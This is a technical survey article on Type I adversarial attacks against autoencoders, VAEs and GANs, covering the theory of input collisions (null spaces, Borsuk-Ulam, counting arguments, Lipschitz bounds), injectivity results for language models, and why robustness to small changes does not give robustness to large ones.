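# Defending autoencoders and GANs against large input changes that leave the output the same

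## The attack and the models it targets

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input, often an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers into a new image. Engineers use autoencoders to compress and clean data, and GANs to produce realistic pictures. In *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker can change the input of such a model beyond recognition and still get almost the same output. They called this a Type I attack to distinguish it from the familiar kind of adversarial example, in which a change too small to notice makes the output badly wrong.

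### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder e, which maps an input x to a latent code z = e(x), and a decoder d, which maps the code to an output called the reconstruction. The whole model is G(x) = d(e(x)). As *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) explains, engineers train the model to reproduce its input. They minimise the reconstruction error, the distance between input and output. The latent code sits at the bottleneck, the narrowest layer, where the encoder and decoder meet. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) used codes of only 32 or 128 numbers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

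The code has too few numbers to hold all the information in the input, so the encoder must discard some. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that if the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best autoencoder is equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. Changing the input along any discarded direction leaves the code, and therefore the output, unchanged. Nonlinear networks discard information in less regular ways. In an extreme case from *Generative Models*, an encoder of unlimited capacity could number its N training images from 1 to N, and a matching decoder could restore each image without loss. The model's owner could not tell from that perfect score how the model treats any other image.

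The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to the code. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the common version, in which the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code. The model then computes the code as z = μ + σ·ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution, and decodes it. The training objective has one term that rewards faithful reconstruction and another that keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution, usually the standard normal. Because of the second term, a user can draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a plausible new picture without using the encoder.

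Because the code is partly random, one image gives slightly different reconstructions on different runs, so in this attack "the same output" can only mean nearly the same output. A decoder that turns most of its code region into plausible pictures will probably also produce one from a noise image, once the encoder has placed that image in the region. This last point is an inference from the design, but it fits what Sun and colleagues found.

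### GANs and StyleGAN

A GAN consists of two networks that engineers train against each other. The generator takes random noise z and outputs a sample G(z). The discriminator takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training works on a single quantity,

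V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

which the updates to the discriminator D raise and the updates to the generator G lower. Afterwards only the generator stays in use. Goodfellow and colleagues already warned that badly balanced training can leave a generator that sends too many values of z to the same picture. That is a collision, meaning two clearly different inputs with the same or nearly the same output, and it arises here without any attacker.

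Sun and colleagues attacked StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) presented in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. StyleGAN has two latent spaces. An eight-layer mapping network turns the input code z, which is 512 numbers long, into an intermediate code w of the same length. An 18-layer synthesis network then produces an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The synthesis network starts from a constant block of numbers learned during training, and at every layer w sets the scale and offset of the image features. Separate random noise at each layer determines details such as the placement of individual hairs.

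Sun and colleagues altered w rather than z because w controls the picture's features directly. An attacker who can submit only z would also have to find a z that the mapping network turns into the wanted w, a step their experiments did not include.

| Model | Input | Output | What Sun and colleagues altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | An image | A reconstruction of the image | Not attacked |
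| VAE | An image | A reconstruction from a randomly drawn code | The image, either directly or through a code that the decoder turns into an image |
| Plain GAN | A random code z | A new image | Not attacked |
| StyleGAN | A random code z, which becomes w | A new image | The intermediate code w |

### Type I and Type II attacks

Let x be the original, the legitimate input whose output the attacker wants to preserve, and let x′ be the attacker's version. Sun and colleagues define a Type I attack by two conditions:

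G(x′) = G(x) and ‖x − x′‖ > ε,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ε is a threshold. In their experiments they relax the equality. An attack succeeds if the inputs are at least a set distance apart and the outputs differ by no more than a second, small amount. For images they report both distances as RMSD, the root mean squared deviation per pixel with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Their algorithm finds x′ step by step, pushing the input away from the original while holding the output in place, and it needs the model's gradients to do so. The attacker must therefore have a copy of the model or a good substitute.

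In a Type II attack, by contrast, x′ stays close to x but G(x′) ends up far from G(x). Sun and colleagues illustrate both types with a VAE for digits. In their Type II example, they alter a "1" slightly, so that a person still reads it as "1", but the VAE reconstructs a "0". In their Type I example, they feed in a noisy, meaningless image and the VAE outputs a clean "1".

The names "Type I" and "Type II" come from statistics and reached generative models through work on classifiers, which are models that assign labels. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compares the classifier with an oracle, a judge (usually a person) whose answer counts as correct. Suppose the task is to detect whether an image shows a "3", and the original image does. If a slight change makes the classifier switch to "8" while the oracle still sees a "3", the error is a false negative, or Type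 II error. If a large change turns the image into an "8" for the oracle but the classifier still labels it "3", the error is a false positive, or Type I error. Tang, Huang and colleagues produced both errors on one digit classifier with 98.64% test accuracy. An autoencoder doesn't output a yes-or-no answer, so the names are only an analogy for generative models.

Tang and colleagues also explain why robustness to one type of attack does not guarantee robustness to both. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is immune to Type II attacks but useless. Similarly, a generator that returned the same face for every code would pass any test based on small changes.

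Work on classifiers often uses the term "invariance-based adversarial example", which can have a narrower definition. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) requires the oracle to give x′ a different but valid label. Images that nobody can label go into a "garbage class" and do not count, which rules out the noise that a VAE restores as a "1". The definition also requires x′ to lie within a set distance of x. Without that limit the attack is trivial, because an attacker who wants the answer "8" could pick any ordinary digit that the classifier mistakes for an "8". Sun and colleagues instead set a minimum distance, and their formula contains no oracle. Findings about one kind of example therefore need to be tested again before they are applied to the other.

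Leaving out the oracle makes the definition easy to compute, but pixel distance measures meaning poorly. Tramèr and colleagues alter a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, each by the same distance. One version replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other only adds random noise. Both versions would therefore fall on the same side of the threshold ε.

The definition also covers behaviour that users may want. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) points out that a narrow code removes some kinds of noise even when nobody trained the model to do so. Cleaning up a speckled "1" and producing a "1" from static differ in degree, and the choice of ε sets the boundary between repair and failure. A defence that made the output follow every change in the input would also prevent the model from removing unwanted noise.

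### What an attacker could gain

The usual setting for these attacks is compression. Kos and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who share a VAE and transmit only latent codes to save bandwidth. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but can't control the transmitted bytes, so the attacker puts a doctored kitten picture on a web page. The sender likes the picture and sends its code, which the receiver's decoder turns into a different image, such as a request for money. The same kind of attack could apply when someone stores compressed files and opens them later, or when an automatic surveillance system analyzes footage that has already passed through the autoencoder. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues offer a similar "hypothetical example" in which a contract changes in transmission.

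All of these are Type II scenarios, in which an innocent-looking input produces a wrong output. In a Type I attack, a sender, or an archive that keeps only codes, takes in a meaningless or altered file, and the decoder later produces a clean picture that nobody submitted. The error carries over to any later step that relies on the output. For example, a face recogniser placed after the decoder could identify a person from a camera image in which no person was recognisable. Sun and colleagues describe the compression case in two sentences and write that the attack "could do harm". They name no victim for the StyleGAN attack, which they value as a way to expose weaknesses in the model.

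*Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (Madden, Dorje and Li, 2025) describes a closely related attack on neural image codecs. These codecs turn an image into numbers, round them, and pack them losslessly into a file. The attack produces pairs of clearly different images that compress to exactly the same file, so the receiver cannot tell which one was compressed. If a digital signature covers the compressed file, an attacker could swap the image and keep the signature valid, or a signer could later claim to have signed the other image.

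Experiments have demonstrated the collisions but not the harms. Sun and colleagues argued that their attack could damage compression, and Madden and colleagues argued that there could be consequences for surveillance and signatures, but neither group observed such damage in a working system. The sender and receiver scenario is also a proposal supported by argument, and the survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) presents it as one.

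### What a defender can see

The main practical difficulty is that the formal definition compares x′ with the original input x, which the defender never has. The defender therefore cannot measure how far x′ is from x. Distance from other inputs is not evidence of an attack either, since a normal photograph of a cat is far from every photograph of a dog. The defender has to rely on indirect signs, and the signs available depend on what the defender can observe.

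- **The sender** holds the input and can run the whole model, so the sender sees input and output together. If the model reconstructs its originals well, the output is a rough copy of the missing original, and a large gap between input and output is a warning. This position is worth little when the sender is the attacker, as in the case of the signer who wants to disown a picture.
- **The receiver** holds only the code and the output decoded from it. If the attacker has matched the code exactly, the receiver has the very bytes that the honest original would have produced, and no test on those bytes can tell the two cases apart. If only the outputs match, the code may still carry some trace of the manipulation.
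- **A GAN service** receives a latent vector and sees the picture that it generates. There was never an input image, and an ordinary GAN has no encoder, so there is no reconstruction error to check. The operator can ask whether the vector looks like a typical random draw. An operator who draws the codes in-house, and accepts none from users, closes this route completely, at the price of any feature that lets users edit or upload codes.

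The two kinds of defence are training and detection. Training defences change the model so that clearly different inputs no longer produce the same output. They protect both the sender and the receiver, but both must switch to the new model, because an encoder and a decoder from different training runs do not work together. Detection defences add a check on the input, the code or the output, and reject whatever looks manipulated. An operator can add such a check to an existing system without changing the model, provided the check runs where signs of manipulation are still detectable.

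Nobody appears to have published a defence designed for Type I attacks on autoencoders or GANs and tested against them. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that defences of any kind were rare for GANs and VAEs. Most of the relevant evidence comes from classifiers, image codecs and defences against Type II attacks, and it is uncertain how much of it applies here.

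## What can be proved about inputs that share an output

An encoder that turns 784 pixels into 20 numbers must give some pairs of clearly different images the same code, whatever its weights or training data. The proof assumes only that the encoder is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the image makes only a small change in the code. If two images share a code, every decoder gives them the same output. A generator turns a few numbers into many, so it doesn't have to give any two inputs the same output.

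### Directions that the encoder ignores

The simplest encoder is linear. It multiplies the image x, written as a column of 784 numbers, by a table W with 20 rows and 784 columns, so that each number in the code is a weighted sum of the pixels. Now add to the image a pattern n for which all 20 weighted sums are zero:

e(x + n) = Wx + Wn = Wx = e(x).

Adding the pattern n to an input doesn't change the encoder's output, because n is orthogonal to every direction the encoder retains. Such patterns make up the null space of W. The input has 784 dimensions and the encoder retains at most 20 directions, so it ignores at least 764 independent directions and any linear combination of them.

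Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far an attacker can go along these directions, but large changes are often still possible. By a standard fact of linear programming, the images that share any given code always include one with at least 764 pixels that are pure black or pure white. If the original is a uniform mid-grey, the RMSD between the two is at least 0.49. If the original is already pure black and white, the argument doesn't guarantee any change, because that image may be the original itself. Some originals share their code with no other image. For example, if the code is just the total brightness, only the all-black image has a code of zero.

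Practical encoders are nonlinear, but most behave almost linearly near any given image. The Jacobian at an image x is the table of rates at which each code number changes with each pixel. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which the code can respond, cannot exceed 20. So at every image, at least 764 independent directions leave the code unchanged to first order. In a smooth encoder, a short step of length t along one of them changes the code by at most order t². If the rank is exactly 20, the implicit function theorem shows that the images near x with exactly the same code form a smooth curved surface of 764 dimensions. An attacker can move along this surface in small steps, correcting the direction after each one. The algorithm of Sun and colleagues in effect does this numerically, while allowing small changes in the output.

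The Jacobian's rank does not show how far an input can move without changing the output, because the surface of inputs that share that output may close up on itself after a short distance. The rank can also make such movement seem possible when it is not. For the code e(x) = ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values, the Jacobian is zero at the all-black image, so it seems that the input could move in any direction without changing the code, but every step away from black increases it.

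The method in *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) suggests that a colliding image can look natural rather than like static. Rombach, Esser and Ommer trained an invertible network to describe the information that another network's internal representation leaves out. They could then hold the representation fixed, draw different values for the missing information and turn each draw into a picture. They deliberately kept to pictures that are likely under the training data. They studied recognition networks, including the face recogniser FaceNet, and did not mount a Type I attack.

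### A pair that every continuous encoder confuses

The Borsuk-Ulam theorem guarantees that some pair of images with the same output differ by a large amount, although the walk from a given original may not produce a large change. According to the theorem, every continuous map from an n-dimensional sphere to n numbers gives the same value to some pair of exactly opposite points. For example, if temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, then at any moment two opposite places have the same temperature and the same pressure.

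The case n = 1 is easy to prove. If temperature varies continuously around a circle, so does the difference between the temperature at a point p and the temperature at the opposite point. Moving p halfway round swaps the two points and reverses the sign of the difference, so somewhere on the way the difference must be zero and the two opposite points must have the same temperature. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (2025) uses the same swap to prove that no continuous map from several numbers to a single number can be one-to-one. Proofs for higher values of n need more topology.

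Applying the theorem to a 20-number code requires a family of images that forms a 20-dimensional sphere. To build one, we split the 784 pixels into 21 blocks of 37 or 38 pixels and give every pixel in block i the same grey value ½ + tᵢ/2, where tᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The 21 settings range over a 21-dimensional cube, and we keep only its boundary, where at least one setting is exactly −1 or 1. Moving each boundary point along its line from the centre turns the boundary into a round 20-dimensional sphere and keeps opposite points opposite. Reversing the sign of every setting gives the opposite point, whose image is the photographic negative of the original. By the theorem, any continuous encoder with 20 outputs gives some image on the boundary the same code as its negative.

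That pair cannot be close together. At least one block is fully black or fully white, and in the negative it has the opposite value. At least 37 pixels therefore flip across the whole range, and

RMSD ≥ √(37/784) ≈ 0.217.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues reached an average input distance of 0.611 on MNIST when they altered the image directly, and 0.213 when they worked through the latent code. The distance the theorem guarantees is about as large as in the weaker, latent-code attack. Their attacks produced outputs that matched only approximately, whereas the theorem gives two inputs with identical codes.

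The same calculation works for other code lengths.

| Numbers the encoder outputs | Blocks | Pixels certain to flip | Guaranteed RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 37 | 0.217 |
| 32 | 33 | 23 | 0.171 |
| 40 | 41 | 19 | 0.156 |
| 128 | 129 | 6 | 0.087 |
| 783 | 784 | 1 | 0.036 |

The row for 40 applies to a VAE with a 20-number code, because two images have the same distribution of outputs only if both the mean and the spread of each code number match. The guaranteed distance shrinks slowly as the code grows, and the guarantee disappears at 784 numbers because the encoder could copy the image.

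The theorem has limits as a description of an attack. The two images are patchworks of grey blocks that need not resemble any data, and the theorem gives no method for finding them. Most importantly, it guarantees only that some pair exists, while an attacker usually starts from a particular original, which may have no partner. For example, the map from x to its norm ‖x‖ is continuous, and almost every input shares its norm with others, but only x = 0 has norm zero.

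The theorem also does not prevent an encoder from giving every image in a finite set its own code. *On a Mechanism Framework of Autoencoders* (2022) proves that this is possible for any finite data set, even if the code is a single number. A model can therefore give all its training images different codes and still give the same code to different images it has never processed.

### Codes with a fixed number of bits

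Computers store codes with limited precision, and the rounding makes the encoder discontinuous, so the Borsuk-Ulam theorem strictly no longer applies. But by the pigeonhole principle, if there are more images than codes, some images must share a code.

With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁶²⁷² possible images of 784 pixels. A code of 20 numbers at 32 bits each has 640 bits, so it can take at most 2⁶⁴⁰ values. At least 2⁵⁶³² images must therefore share the same code. This holds for every encoder, continuous or not, whatever its architecture or training.

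The count also implies that some images with the same code are far apart, because so many images do not fit into a small region of image space. Among all regions of a given greatest width, a ball has the largest volume, and a ball that holds 2⁵⁶³² images must be fairly wide. At least two images with the same code therefore differ by an RMSD of 0.27 or more, which is larger than the distance from the Borsuk-Ulam argument.

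When a codec's files vary in length, there are 2ᴮ⁺¹ − 1 different files of at most B bits, counting the empty one. A codec whose files are always smaller than the raw images must therefore give some images the same file. A lossless format avoids this by making some files longer than the raw image.

A counting argument proves that collisions exist, but an attacker also has to find them. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns files of almost any length into 256 bits, so it has an enormous number of collisions, but its designers made them as hard to find as they could, and nobody has published one. With a neural encoder, an attacker can follow gradients towards a match, which is how Madden, Dorje and Li found their collisions. The difficulty of the search in a given model has to be measured by experiment.

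### How long a code must be to keep real data apart

Almost all of the 2⁶²⁷² images are static that no camera would produce. A defender might accept collisions among those and require only that real images have different codes. Researchers usually study this by assuming that real data lie on a data manifold, a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) gives the example of a video of a simple pendulum. Each frame may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, but two numbers, the angle and the velocity, describe the pendulum's state completely.

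Kvalheim and Sontag prove that a continuous encoder and decoder can reproduce every point of the manifold perfectly if and only if the manifold embeds in the code space, which means that a faithful copy of it fits there without touching itself. *Least Volume Analysis* (2024) likewise proves that a continuous autoencoder with zero error embeds its data, so the length of the code, k, cannot be less than the dimension of the data manifold, m.

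If k is smaller than m, even some real data points must share a code. Kvalheim and Sontag prove this by placing a small k-dimensional sphere inside any patch of the manifold and applying the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, which implies that two opposite points on the sphere get the same code. The decoder can return only one output for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Every patch, however small, therefore has a minimum error that depends on the patch and not on the network.

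**If k equals m**, the answer depends on the manifold's shape. A one-number code can represent a straight line segment but not a circle. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using the angle, the obvious one-number label for a point on a circle. The angles 359° and 0° belong to neighbouring points but lie at opposite ends of the scale, so the encoder has to cut the circle somewhere.

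*Why should autoencoders work?* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2023) proves that if the manifold is closed, meaning finite in extent and without an edge, the worst reconstruction error is at least the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally near to all of its points. At least one point on that circle must therefore be reconstructed at a distance of 1 or more from its original position. The paper also proves that the error can be arbitrarily small on all but an arbitrarily small part of the manifold. Kvalheim and Sontag trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on 1,000 points from two interlocked circles. The network cut each circle open and made large errors only in two small regions.

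Those small regions would interest an attacker more than their size suggests. As the input crosses the cut, the code must go back through the whole range of values it took on the rest of the circle, so almost every point on the circle shares its code with some point inside the cut. This follows from continuity, but nobody appears to have tested it as an attack. A low average error would not reveal the problem, since Kvalheim and Sontag also show that the mean squared error can be made arbitrarily small. The rapid change inside the cut is also a weakness against small perturbations.

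**If k is at least 2m**, there is always an encoder that gives every point on a smooth data manifold a different code. This follows from Whitney's embedding theorem, which guarantees that every smooth manifold of dimension m fits into a space of 2m dimensions without intersecting itself. For example, a 10-dimensional data manifold would fit into a 20-number code. However, training may not find such an encoder. Batson and colleagues, who wanted to use autoencoders to detect unusual events in particle physics, argue that making the code longer than the data dimension does not fix the problems they found.

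Another option is to give the code space the same shape as the data, for instance a circular code for circular data. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) shows that if the manifold has a non-trivial shape, such as a circle, an encoder that is faithful on the data must be discontinuous somewhere outside them. For example, each point on a circle can be encoded by its direction from the centre, but that direction is undefined at the centre.

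An encoder that gives every real image a different code can still give static the same code as a real image. At every real digit, an encoder that compresses 784 pixels to 20 numbers has at least 764 independent directions in which changing the image leaves the code unchanged to first order. Most of these directions lead away from the data, toward images that nobody would read as digits. The static that the VAE of Sun and colleagues reconstructed as a clean "1" is one such image. A longer code could prevent two real digits from sharing a code, but unless it is about as long as the image, a digit and static can still share one.

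### Why generators are different

StyleGAN turns a 512-number code into a colour image of 3,145,728 numbers, which leaves ample room for every code to have its own picture. For example, a generator that wrote the 512 numbers into the first 512 colour values and left the rest black would have no collisions. A linear generator with randomly drawn weights has no null directions, with probability one. By another form of Whitney's theorem, an arbitrarily small adjustment makes any smooth nonlinear generator one-to-one if it maps a bounded region of m dimensions into 2m + 1 or more dimensions.

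Any collisions in a generator therefore come from its design or its training. StyleGAN has them by design, because its mapping network first rescales the code z to a standard length, so z and 2z produce the same picture if the noise inputs stay the same. Other designs could merge codes through a layer narrower than the code, as an encoder does with its inputs. Training can also merge codes, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned.

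No theorem therefore rules out a GAN without collisions, whereas a VAE that compresses images must have collisions somewhere in the full space of images. This advantage of GANs is limited because the attack does not need an exact collision. On StyleGAN, Sun and colleagues accepted outputs that differed by an average RMSD of 0.049. Their results are compatible with a synthesis network that never produces exactly the same picture from two different values of w.

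### From one-to-one to a guaranteed distance

A map is injective, or one-to-one, if different inputs never give the same output. It is locally injective if this holds for inputs close enough to each other. The difference matters because many convenient tests examine a model one point at a time.

Imagine winding an endless line round a circle:

G(t) = (cos t, sin t).

A decoder that maps a number t to the point at angle t on a circle has a Jacobian that never vanishes, and two nearby values of t always give different points. But t and t + 2π give the same point, as do t and t + 200π, and checking the Jacobian at every t would not reveal this. Kvalheim and Sontag use decoders with such collisions between distant codes on purpose. Their covering maps wrap a flat code space round a closed data manifold, so that the code of a moving system can keep growing while the decoded output goes round and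 round.

Even global injectivity is too weak for a defence. The map G(t) = t/1000 never gives two inputs the same output, yet an attacker can move the input by 1 and shift the output by only 0.001. What stops a Type I attack is a lower Lipschitz bound, a number α > 0 such that

‖G(x) − G(x′)‖ ≥ α‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. Read in reverse, the inequality means that if two outputs differ by at most ξ, the inputs differ by at most ξ/α. If a successful attack must also move the input by at least ζ, none exists when α is greater than ξ/ζ.

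In the direct attack on MNIST by Sun and colleagues, the inputs moved by 0.611 on average and the outputs by 0.059, a ratio of just under 0.1. A model with α = 0.1 on those inputs would have ruled out an attack with those distances. An autoencoder whose code is shorter than its input cannot have a positive α over all images, because the two inputs in the Borsuk-Ulam pair differ but give the same output. It could have a positive α over the data manifold alone, and a generator could have one over all the codes it accepts. Some training methods aim for such a bound, though the need to stay stable against small changes limits how they can reach it.

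α also depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying every output by 1,000 multiplies α by 1,000 without making the outputs any easier to tell apart, so a value of α is meaningful only for a fixed scale, such as pixels from 0 to 1.

### What the result on language models implies

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for text-generating language models, almost surely gives every prompt its own internal representation. This result seems at first to contradict the claim that encoders must lose information. The model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The representation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at the last token and uses to predict the next one.

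The proof has four steps.

1. The vector depends on the model's weights in a very regular way: it is a real-analytic function, one that a power series describes near every point. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is therefore also analytic in the weights. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. For each pair of prompts, some choice of weights separates the two vectors. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere.
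3. The vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs. All the bad sets together still have no volume, and randomly drawn initial weights miss them with probability one.
4. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. After any finite number of steps, the weights still miss the bad sets with probability one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched six language models for collisions, which they defined as two prompts whose vectors are less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620. They then reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without an error, from the internal states of GPT-2 Small. They used the states at every token position, which hold more information than the last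 vector alone.

None of this applies directly to images with continuous pixel values. The third step needs a finite set of inputs, a condition that von Strauss (2025) calls crucial in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the components of a Transformer are not injective when the inputs are continuous. It adds that an arbitrary input constructed to match a model's output need not resemble the original, which nearly describes a Type I attack. Nikolaou and colleagues leave Transformers for images as an open problem.

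Digital images form a finite set, so a code can in principle give each one a different output, but this offers little protection. For example, a code could be a single weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights drawn at random. Two different images get the same sum only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero. In exact arithmetic, this one-number code therefore almost surely separates all 2⁶²⁷² digital images. This doesn't contradict the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, because the colliding pair it guarantees may use shades of grey between the 256 permitted levels. But the sums lie so close together that any real computer rounds huge numbers of them to the same value. An attacker who needs only a similar output would gain almost as much from this injective code as from one with exact collisions.

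*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from internal vectors to the model's output probabilities, and repeats the warning that real models compute with finite precision. Von Strauss studied the effect of precision directly in Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Besides exact collisions, he examined the margin, which is the smallest distance between the vectors of two different prompts, and a lower Lipschitz constant, which measures how far the vector moves for each token that differs between two prompts. He proved that vectors in a finite set cannot collide if each moves by less than half the margin, and that beyond this point some disturbance will merge two of them.

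Von Strauss's experiments are consistent with this. He found no collisions when he rounded the vectors to 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in 4-bit models, but they had reduced the precision of the weights, not the vectors. Von Strauss's estimates of the lower Lipschitz constant also shrank as prompts became longer, although at full precision the models remained injective on all the prompts he tried.

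These measurements come from samples of ordinary text. To limit the influence of outliers, von Strauss reports the boundary of the worst 1% of cases rather than the single worst case, which is the one an attacker would search for. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) tested models of genetic sequences and found no two sampled sequences with the same representation, but it states that this does not establish injectivity. Such sampling would be even weaker evidence for an autoencoder or a GAN under a Type I attack, where an optimiser chooses the inputs and a near match is enough.

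## Why resistance to small changes does not give resistance to large ones

Most defences against adversarial examples make a model respond less to small changes in its input. A model can pass every test of resistance to small changes and still produce the same output after a large one, because the two failures have largely different causes. The evidence comes mostly from classifiers, where a person can say which label is right.

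### Unnecessary and missing features

Tang and colleagues trace Type I and Type II attacks to two kinds of mismatch between the features a classifier uses and those the oracle uses. Type II attacks alter unnecessary features, which only the classifier uses, so its answer changes and the oracle's does not. Type I attacks alter missing features, which only the oracle uses, so the oracle's answer changes while the classifier's stays the same.

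Their example has three features. The oracle uses x₁ and x₂, while the classifier has learned to use x₁ and x₃ and gets every training sample right. They give no formulas, but the description fits a simple case where the oracle answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is positive, the classifier answers "yes" when x₁ + x₃ is positive, and x₂ equals x₃ in all the training data.

| Sample (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Oracle | Classifier | Outcome |
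|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2, yes | 2, yes | Agreement |
| (1, 1, −2) | 2, yes | −1, no | Type II error |
| (1, −2, 1) | −1, no | 2, yes | Type I error |

More data of the same kind would not expose either error, since x₂ and x₃ never differ in it. A defence that stops the classifier from using x₃ ends the Type II attack, but the classifier still ignores x₂. Tang and colleagues warn that such a defence may make Type I attacks easier. They admit that real features overlap and do not lie along separate axes as they do in the example.

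An autoencoder is most likely to miss features that never varied in its training images. The corners of MNIST digits are almost always black, so recording them does not help an encoder in training. An attacker could then fill the corners with little effect on the match. This is an inference from how autoencoders are trained, and Tang and colleagues did not test it.

### The two spheres

Their second example can be worked out exactly. The task is to tell whether a point with 100 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 0.8 or on a sphere of radius 1.0 with the same centre. The network has one layer of 90 hidden units that square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it computes

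f(z) = α₁z₁² + … + α₉₀z₉₀² − 1,

and the sign of the result is its answer. The coordinates z₉₁ to z₁₀₀ don't appear, so they are missing features. Tang and colleagues trained the network on 64 million random points and measured an error rate below 1 in 10,000 on 100,000 new ones.

To attack it, they take a point on the inner sphere, keep the first 90 coordinates and raise the last ten until the point reaches the outer sphere. The network's output cannot change. They print √((1 − 0.8²)/10) ≈ 0.190 as the new value for each of the ten coordinates, but that lands on the outer sphere only if all ten were zero before. The correct value is

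√((1 − z₁² − … − z₉₀²)/10).

At a typical inner point, the first 90 squares add up to 0.576. The printed value would give a radius of 0.967, which is short of the outer sphere. The correct value is about 0.206. This error does not affect the paper's conclusion.

The network can be this accurate while ignoring ten coordinates because a random point's squared length is spread roughly evenly over all 100. An idealised version with equal weights answers "outer" when the first 90 squares add up to more than 0.64. It never misclassifies an inner point, since all 100 squares of such a point add up to exactly 0.64, and it misclassifies only about 8 in a million random outer points. A test on 100,000 points would find less than one error on average, yet an attacker can move every inner point to the outer sphere without changing the network's answer.

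In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) attacked a similar classifier, which ignored 10 of 500 coordinates, in both ways. They could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. Starting from the outer sphere, they could move some of a point's length from the coordinates the classifier used into the ones it ignored. The point stayed on the outer sphere, but the classifier labeled it as inner. Neither attack worked from the other sphere, so an evaluator who tried only one would have missed one of the two kinds of failure.

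This complicates Tang and colleagues' account, because the same missing coordinates caused both kinds of error. However, the second kind was not a small-change attack in the usual sense, because in the idealised version of the 100-coordinate network, a typical outer point would have to move by about 0.32, more than the gap of 0.2 between the spheres.

### Upper and lower bounds

An upper Lipschitz bound is a number L such that

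‖G(x) − G(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. Many Type II defences aim, directly or in effect, to make L small near the data, so that a small step in the input can't move the output far. Resistance to Type I attacks needs the lower bound α to be large enough. A constant function has L = 0, the best possible value against Type II attacks, and α = 0, the worst possible value against Type I attacks.

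For a linear map, L is the largest singular value, which is the most the map stretches any direction, and α is the smallest singular value. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two can vary independently. For example, a map might multiply one input by 10 and another by 0.01. A defence that cuts the factor of 10 to 1 makes the worst small-change attack ten times weaker. But the attacker can still move the second input by 10 and shift the output by only 0.1.

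The two goals are compatible, since a rotation has L = α = 1 and resists both attacks. The same is true of a perfect autoencoder on its data, where G(x) = x. Over all possible images, though, a compressing autoencoder has α = 0, and a defence that lowers L does not raise α. A classifier has a further difficulty, because it must give the same answer to very different pictures of the same thing.

### What classifiers discard

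Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave the first careful definitions of the large-change failure. The pre-image of an input x at some layer is the set of all inputs that produce the same values there. Let G be any layer of the network, its final scores or its decision, and let o be the oracle. Then x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example of x if

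G(x′) = G(x) and o(x′) ≠ o(x).

A change to the input is semantic if it alters the oracle's answer and a nuisance if it does not. This definition sets no limit on distance, unlike the later one by Tramèr and colleagues. It is close to Sun and colleagues' definition, but uses the oracle's answer instead of a distance threshold.

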